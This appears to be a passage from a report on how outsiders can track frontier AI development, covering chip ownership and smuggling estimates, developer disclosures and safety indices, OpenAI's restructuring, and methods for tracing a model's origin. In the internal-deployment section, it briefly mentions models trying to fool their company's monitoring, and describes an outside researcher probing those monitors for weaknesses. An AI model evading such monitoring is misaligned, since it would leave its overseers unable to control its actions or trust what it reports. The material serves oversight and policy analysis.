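Since Koopmanschap and Barten's split leaves out smuggling as a separate category, it needs an update. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI assumes that these chips did not come from its largest named owners, so they belong in the "other" category:

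| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 million |
| Smuggled into China | 0.66 million |
| Others | 2.7 million |

The smuggling figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations in indictments and news reports add up to almost 300,000 H100e. To account for undetected cases, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

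Most of the 2.7 million H100e in the last row are probably not secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses with their own chips, and American national laboratories. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this category, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

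That million is a judgement, and the underlying data are too rough for a more exact figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a mistake in handling Oracle's chips had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100e until the researchers corrected it in April. The error was as big as the gap Koopmanschap and Barten want to explain. Their figure works best as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, because reaching it would require one owner to have nearly all the untraced chips at a single site two thirds the size of Colossus 2.

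The split is also a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100e, a tenth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025. If the share of the world's chips that is unaccounted for stays at 5%, the amount unaccounted for will grow as fast as the total.

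### Known chips with unknown users

Less is known about who uses AI chips than about who owns them. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five American labs with the most computing power add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total running worldwide at about 16 million, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its installation. The other 10 million or so were used outside these five labs, ten times the one million H100e with no known owner.

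Much of the computing power that cloud companies rent out runs advertising systems, smaller developers' models, and research in fields such as biology and robotics, but some customers could be training large models. If SSI rented its chips, they would appear in these data only as part of a cloud company's total. The same is true of chips rented across borders, such as those Oracle rents to ByteDance.

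ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to those they own, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). A ChinaTalk article that starts from demand reaches the same figure. It estimates that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100e, then assumes that only 20% of the fleet's capacity is in use. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

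Satellites can't show which models a company has finished. A developer may use its best model only for its own research, running it in the same buildings as its public models and often using very little of their capacity. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An observer could follow a data centre's construction for two years without learning that the model trained there exists.

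Labs that release models can still disclose little about how they made them. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's website, where developers share open-weight models. News outlets have widely reported that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model descriptions or technical reports.

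Government programmes are even harder to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputing had risen while that of governments and universities had shrunk. This suggests that states are not secretly in the lead, but the dataset could include only systems the researchers knew about. Barnett expects states to be reluctant to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. That would be a problem even for a government with nothing to hide, because its rivals could not confirm that it was hiding nothing.

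### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also train one model at several sites, with each site doing part of the work and exchanging results with the others. Companies already do this with large data centres. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra, its top model of 2023, in more than one data centre, and outside estimates put that training run at about 5 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but didn't say how much computing it used. Because developers seldom say where they train, outsiders can't identify the largest such run, but there have probably been bigger ones since these two.

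Splitting a training run across several sites makes the total computing power behind a model harder to estimate, though the buildings are no harder to find. Five sites that look like separate projects may be training the same model, so an estimate for a single campus is only a minimum for the computing power the developer could use for one model.

Training across many small sites would be the more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100e would have the same capacity as one 100,000 H100e facility, but each would draw only about 5 MW, below the 10 MW limit. If they worked together perfectly, they could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

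Training across several sites wastes time because the connections between them are slow, and public attempts have been small. In 2024 Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so C = 6ND gives 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large data centres unless governments prohibit large runs, because developers would otherwise have little reason to accept the inconvenience. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for unusual data transfers between sites, but doubts that this would catch a skilled operator.

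### What people and records can add

Staff may know things that images can't show, such as what a model can do, whether the company uses it internally and which customer has rented a building. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, partly because insiders can check many kinds of claims. Two local pathologists, for example, supplied important evidence about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. However, an employee may know only part of a project or have a grudge, and a small project has fewer people who could speak up.

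Hiring is another clue. Barnett argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. A halt in publishing can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An AI lab that publishes little is weaker evidence, because many companies now do so for commercial reasons. The evidence would be stronger if a lab's researchers all stopped publishing soon after it had raised billions of dollars.

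Suppliers have more reliable numbers. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can ask where the other 50,000 or so are, though the gap doesn't prove that Megaspeed did anything wrong. Supplier checks can also fail. A broker told reporters that Nvidia had sent staff to inspect one $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

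Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three others make the fast memory those chips need. A record that starts at the factory works equally well whether a chip ends up in a huge campus or a container. But it can't locate the millions of chips already sold, and governments would need the companies' cooperation to keep the record. Confirming where the chips are could also require inspections that states would have to agree on.

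Financial records are most useful for companies with public shareholders. When CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, it disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used these figures and later power disclosures to estimate the company's 2025 fleet. It then checked the estimate by calculating that the fleet would bring in $4.93 billion at typical rental prices, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. Outside observers can't run this check on a private lab that doesn't publish its accounts.

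Trade records can reveal chips that neither buyer nor seller has announced. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although customs figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons. Records can also reveal purchases too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates security threats, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought.

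### Whether large projects will stay visible

Some people think a frontier project is too big to keep secret. It needs a lot of electricity, chips from a few suppliers, billions of dollars and some of the world's best-known researchers, and someone only has to notice one of these. The largest sites are also growing quickly: Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

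The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of the public learned what it was for only when the first bomb fell on Japan, but Soviet spies had been inside it for years. A large AI project might likewise be hidden from journalists and researchers while rival governments know about it.

Koopmanschap and Barten, like Barnett, think that observers will stop being able to detect projects by their size. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, work that takes 100,000 H100e today would fit into 10,000 in about two years and into 1,000 in about four. At the fast end, the drop to 10,000 would take seven months.

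The disagreement is partly about what observers are trying to find. A government that wants to stop anyone from building a model with a given dangerous ability has to worry about smaller sites every year, and satellites will eventually be little help. Someone tracking the frontier has an easier job, because the improvements that let a small site build such a model also let the leaders build better ones in their much larger data centres. A project in a small building that needs two years to match today's best models will probably be two years behind when it finishes.

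That reasoning fails if one lab discovers a far more efficient method and keeps it secret. Barnett treats this as speculative, but if it happened, a small lab could reach the frontier without building anything visible in satellite images.

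## What developers disclose about their aims and methods

Satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a developer has, but not what it is trying to build. To learn that, outsiders mostly read what the developer publishes about itself and compare this with how it spends its money, whom it hires and which models it releases.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to list every project working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The first list, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), included 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum found them by searching the web, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference papers, 11 technical surveys and two online lists.

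Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020). They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. This time they found 72 projects in 37 countries.

They counted a project as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post. They identified a project's goals only from explicit statements by the project or its team. They counted any military collaboration or funding, even for basic research, as a military connection, and recorded "no connection" only if the project itself said it had none.

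| Attribute | The 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stated goals (some had several) | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 11 mentions of other goals, 18 unknown |
| Work on AGI safety | 18 active, 12 acknowledged the issue, 4 dismissed it, 38 unknown |
| Military connections | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unknown |
| Lead country | 32 United States, 5 China, 4 United Kingdom, 29 elsewhere, 2 unknown |

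Only three of the 72 projects said they wanted to make money, though 45 were at least partly in companies. Stated goals partly reflected the type of institution. Most of the companies talked about benefiting humanity, while 12 of the 15 academic projects talked about advancing knowledge.

The second survey also identified 25 projects that were active in 2017 but that the first had missed. Of these, 24 were on the 2020 list and one had since stopped. That makes at least 70 projects in 2017, of which Baum had found 64%. Six of the 70 had no public presence at the time, so nobody could have found them by searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about six more projects had no public presence in 2020.

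The surveys also selected projects by their aims, which is a bigger weakness for anyone tracking frontier AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. A one-person project on GitHub could qualify, but the 72 projects do not include Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design that most language models use.

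Trackers such as Epoch AI now mostly start from resources and models, governments have set up registers, and other groups grade how companies behave. None of them sorts developers by goal the way the surveys did. Sorting by goal would be less useful now that several of the largest companies say they are aiming for AGI or beyond.

### What a developer's own documents show

A mission statement or charter states an organisation's purpose, usually so broadly that almost any conduct fits. A safety framework is more specific and describes which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the tests the developer ran on it and the results.

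Some developers also publish the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything, and a behaviour specification, which sets out how they want the model to act. Outsiders can compare these with what the model does, which they cannot do with a mission statement.

A company can rewrite its framework at any time, so old copies are worth keeping. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Someone who read only the current versions would not know about the earlier, stronger promises.

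A developer chooses most of the tests in its system card. It usually publishes the card only when it releases the model, by which time it may have been using the model internally for months.

Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans before it announces them. A sudden increase in advertisements for chip designers, for example, would suggest that a company wanted its own chips. Epoch AI saves Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings every day, so researchers can still consult them after the companies take them down. But a company may not fill every job it advertises, and one posting may cover several jobs or none.

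Financial data are harder to embellish, especially once auditors have checked them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are strong evidence that the company is trying to build and sell much larger systems, but they don't show how much of the computing went to safety research.

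### Scoring transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), compares companies on 100 indicators, such as whether each discloses its model's size and where its training data came from. "Foundation model" is CRFM's name for a model that can serve many purposes. Academics at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have run the comparison since 2023, and the 2025 edition is the latest found.

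The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and design. An outsider who wants to estimate the training compute of one of their models with C = 6ND therefore has to guess the number of parameters (N) as well as the number of training tokens (D).

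The five developers of open-weight models scored higher for transparency on average than the other eight, but releasing weights did not guarantee openness in other areas. Two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26.

The index also provides some evidence that scoring companies can get them to disclose more. The ten companies in the first edition averaged 37. Six months later, for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying only on public information. The average rose to 58, largely because the companies released previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators each.

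In 2025 the average score fell by 17 points, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Part of the fall in scores came from the researchers adding new indicators and making some old ones stricter, so the drop in participation is better evidence that companies had become less willing to cooperate.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, so a company that behaves badly can still score well if it discloses what it does. IBM, the most transparent company in the index, is also far from the frontier, so people tracking frontier developers have little reason to watch it. The scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) judged OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google on Gemini 2.5, all of which the companies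 have since replaced.

### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes an index twice a year that grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

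Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores. The table compares the results with the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

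| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

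Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. If five experts graded an area and one of them changed a B to a C, that alone would lower the company's overall score by slightly more:

1 ÷ 5 experts ÷ 6 areas = 0.033

The institute also added an expert to the panel and introduced two indicators between the editions. xAI's fall of 0.52 is too large for these changes to explain. The order of the top three has not changed.

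The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot tell whether a company has bad practices or has just not disclosed what it does. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. DeepSeek did not, and it may do safety work that is unknown outside the company, though it could have described that work if it wanted credit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that a grade is an opinion about a company and does not certify that its model is safe to use.

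The institute's own position may also affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can reasonably disagree with the ban and still be careful, so readers who don't share the institute's views are better off looking at the separate areas before the overall grade. The published grading sheets are more useful to these readers than the grades because the sheets list the evidence for each company.

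### OpenAI's stated aim and its conduct

OpenAI is a good test of how far outsiders can check a stated aim, because it has stated one since 2015 and has changed a great deal over that time. In its 2018 charter, it describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded a humanitarian goal and active work on safety. In 2020 OpenAI was already one of four projects in the largest size category of their survey, which started at about 50 full-time staff.

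American charities have to describe their mission in their annual tax returns, which creates a dated record. For years OpenAI wrote in its returns that it would pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it left this out of its return for 2024.

The spending fits the part of the mission about building AGI. OpenAI's bill for cloud computing in 2025 was about three times the previous year's, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and its spending on computing is still growing about threefold each year. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, also stated a more specific aim, which was to have an AI system able to do the work of a research intern by September 2026. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.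 The researchers were clearly handing much more work to AI, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI met its target.

The evidence on safety is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to that much. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of assessing severe risks from its models. The salary of $555,000 a year was a sign that the company took the work seriously, but the position was vacant.

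The Future of Life Institute's expert panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026 because it runs a broad set of tests and lets outsiders examine models before release. The panel also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely, rather than afterwards, and that its leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

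There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but no measurement could settle whether it is doing so for all of humanity, since nearly any product benefits somebody. The promise of 20% of computing could be checked, because it included a number and a journalist could ask the people on the team whether they had received it.

### Reporting on models used inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that developers use for their own research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of what companies should report about these models. Their list covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's computing systems. It includes models that customers can also use, because a public model that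 writes the code for its successor may need as much attention as a secret one.

They group the information under four headings:

| Heading | Examples of what to report | What outsiders could learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing that goes to these models | How fast AI research is speeding up | Rivals learn its plans, or speed up in response |
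| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | How serious an accident could be | Rivals copy its methods; critics object to the lack of supervision |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models; whether they have tried to fool the monitoring | Whether the safeguards work | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, learn how to get around them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Who controls the most capable systems | Embarrassment over weak procedures |

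Some companies already publish some information about their aims and methods. Anthropic has said that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for safety for 24 hours before its staff could widely use it, and that staff reported being four times as productive with it on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors coding agents inside the company.

If a company won't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four things: the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last seems the most valuable, because outsiders could follow it over time. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, people would know that AI was changing its own successors with much less supervision.

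Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, companies would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or independent evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The proposal leaves open what counts as significant, so a company that doesn't want to report early could decide that a change was minor. The 90-day deadline limits how long it could delay, and would fit with the confidential quarterly summaries that California's law requires and New York's will require.

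A report can also be false, and nobody can check it against the facts without access to the company. Charnock and colleagues are therefore optimistic when they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. They also suggest independent checks, which are a better answer. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks.

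### How a published mission changed OpenAI's plans

Most of this information reaches the public as news about rankings and broken promises. When the July 2026 index came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and suggested that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Such headlines can embarrass a company but don't oblige it to do anything.

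OpenAI's restructuring shows how critics can use a developer's published aims to challenge its decisions. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business since the business was created in 2019. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest alongside profit. Critics, including former employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The critics relied mainly on OpenAI's founding documents and charter to argue that the nonprofit could not give up control of the technology it existed to keep safe.

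In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In October 2025 the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, which OpenAI accepted in writing. One condition required the nonprofit to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the company's board.

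OpenAI met that condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That overlap is a fair reason to doubt the board's independence, but OpenAI did drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI was under pressure from critics and from a lawsuit by Elon Musk over the same issue. The critics' case worked because OpenAI was a charity, so its stated purpose was legally binding and two officials had the power to enforce it. No official has that power over an ordinary company's mission statement. Even for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce the duty to consider the public, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the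 shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### Empty statements, secrets and races

Requiring companies to publish more may produce more documents without revealing much about what they do. Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of projects that said they were working on AGI but showed almost no other sign of it, and the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index consider public commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. This is a good reason to ask companies about specific things that can be checked. But specific promises are also the ones a company can be caught breaking, so companies that make them get worse press than those that promise nothing. Someone comparing developers should give a company some credit for having made the promise.

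Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer required to publish any problems it finds has a reason not to look very hard, so publication can leave a company knowing less about itself. Confidential reviews reduce this problem, but Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information privately, and that this cannot earn public trust by itself. Developers could still tell the public that a review took place, who did it and whether they fixed the problems it found, without revealing the details.

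The objection that disclosure would expose secrets is partly right. A description of how a company trains a model to be honest would help an attacker little, but the exact design of the system that monitors for misbehaviour could help a lot. Commercial secrets are harder for outsiders to judge. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason had mattered. Companies could give such figures to regulators first and publish them later, when rivals have less to gain from them.

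Some theory supports the fear of a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team would drop its safety to 0 if that let it win. A leader who is 0.3 ahead can therefore have a safety level of at most 0.3, because with any more the rival would overtake it. If the teams are level, the limit is 0. In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, take fewer risks because they can't tell how much safety they would have to give up to win.

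Real developers can already measure one another's public models within hours of release, so most of the knowledge that drives the race in this model is available anyway. Disclosures about internal models would add to it. A company that learned its rival had a much better system, or had moved half its computing to automated research, might well skimp on safety to catch up. That risk is a reason to send both kinds of information to regulators and not to the public, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for detailed computing data. It is a much weaker reason to withhold information about safeguards. A developer that learns its rival reviews every change to its training process has no new reason to hurry, and may feel less need to skip its own reviews.

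## Tracing a model back to the organisation that trained it

Developers' disclosures don't help someone who has a model and doesn't know who trained it. In the earlier example, investigators traced the forged invoices to an open-weight model with an unfamiliar name. To identify its developer, an investigator has to compare the model with others from known developers.

An investigator may want to know any of three things:

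1. Is a service running the model it advertises?
2. Did somebody make this model by altering that one?
3. Who trained the original?

A model called Miqu shows why it helps to distinguish between who trained a model, who altered it and who published it. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu's weights on Hugging Face, and people suspected that it came from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. He said Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, later compared the weights and confirmed the link to Llama 2. Their test could not have shown that Mistral did the retraining, which we know only because Mensch admitted it. The law may give different duties to Meta, which trained the original,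 Mistral, which altered it, and the employee who published it.

### Comparing the weights of two models

Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Training changes these numbers, but retraining a finished model usually leaves them close to what they were. Two models that started from different random numbers don't resemble each other in this way, even if their developers used the same data.

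Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small components called hidden units. The test relies on the fact that reordering these units, with their connections intact, doesn't change the model's answers. So if two models are unrelated, the order of the units in one should match the order in the other no better than a random order would.

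Take two toy models with one layer of five units and one weight per unit:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The statistic is the distance between the models, here the sum of the squared differences. Each pair of weights differs by 0.1, so the distance is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. Five units can stand in 120 different orders, and the investigator calculates the distance for each order of A's units. The actual order gives the smallest distance. The next best, which swaps units 1 and 4, gives 0.11. The p-value is the share of orders that match B at least as well as the actual one:

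p = 1 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.008

If the models were unrelated, this would have only a 1 in 120 chance of happening, which is different from a 1 in 120 chance that they are unrelated. An investigator who compared A with 100 unrelated models would expect a p-value this low about once, so testing against a long list of possible parents requires much stronger evidence.

A layer in a model of the size Zhu and colleagues tested has about 11,000 units, too many to try every order. They tried 99 random orders and counted the original as the hundredth, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.01. For stronger evidence, they used another statistic, pairing each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measuring how closely the pairs followed the original order. For related models, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent.

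Researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 by further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2.

These tests need two models with the same design and assume nobody has disguised either one. Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust version that compares how the models' units respond to the same text. It works across different designs and showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like valid p-values, but this is not mathematically guaranteed for other pairs.

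More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite in *modelDNA*. Their tool compares a suspect model with a library of known models, combining four kinds of similarity. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, which takes about two minutes. In tests on models whose publishers had documented the parent, it picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models scored. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

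Even with 0 errors out of 107, the true error rate could be almost 3%, which would produce many false alarms in a scan of all of Hugging Face. A "no match" result also doesn't rule out that a model was derived from another, since the tool gave that result for SOLAR, whose makers had openly built it by adding layers to an existing model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) describes a method that handles some structural changes better and could still identify a model's source after up to 70% of its weights had been removed.

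### Identifying a model from its answers

Investigators often have no access to the weights and can only send a model questions. Asking the model who made it is a poor test. In December 2024, some of DeepSeek V3's replies to users identified it as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers. A company can also instruct a model to use any name.

It works better to ask questions that different models answer in characteristic ways. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sent each model eight chosen questions, converted the answers into a list of numbers and looked for the closest match among known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

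Hidden instructions from the company running a service can change a model's answers and make the model harder to recognise. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore uses questions that suit the service, such as medical questions for a medical assistant. A good question is narrow enough that a model answers it much the same way each time, but not so easy that every model gives the same answer. The method puts these questions to a set of candidate models, has them continue the service's own answers, and compares how the models reply to follow-up questions.

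With 27 candidate models and 18 different sets of hidden instructions, the researchers' first guess was right 80.6% of the time, about 32 percentage points better than the existing method they compared it with. The right model was among their top five guesses 92.1% of the time. This is accurate enough to narrow down the candidates, but the first guess is wrong about one time in five, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

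Altered models are even harder to trace. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that LLMmap identified the right parent for only 5 of 22 suspect models, and had it among the top three candidates for 11. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with a statistical test that, like LLMmap, needs only the models' answers. More than 90% of the model pairs it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs.

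Most of these figures come from models that nobody had tried to disguise. *Stemma* (2026), another test of whether one model derives from another, explicitly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or the service running it to evade the test. Ordinary further training can also weaken the evidence.

### Services that may be selling a different model

Some customers buy access to the leading models through unofficial resellers, because the developer charges too much or doesn't sell in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 offers from three of the resellers with LLMmap, a tool for identifying models, and 11 did not match the advertised model.

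To test how reliable this result was, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest offers would produce about one false alarm, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the 11 that were flagged.

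LLMmap's identifications are less convincing. It matched seven of the 11 cases to a different model from the same developer, and the other four to another developer's model. Two of those four were services offered as GPT-5 that it matched to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, which a model as small as GLM-4-9B could not have done. Something was probably wrong with these services, but customers were probably not getting GLM-4-9B.

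A correct match can also mislead. LLMmap matched all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the genuine model, but those versions answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the real model with less time to reason.

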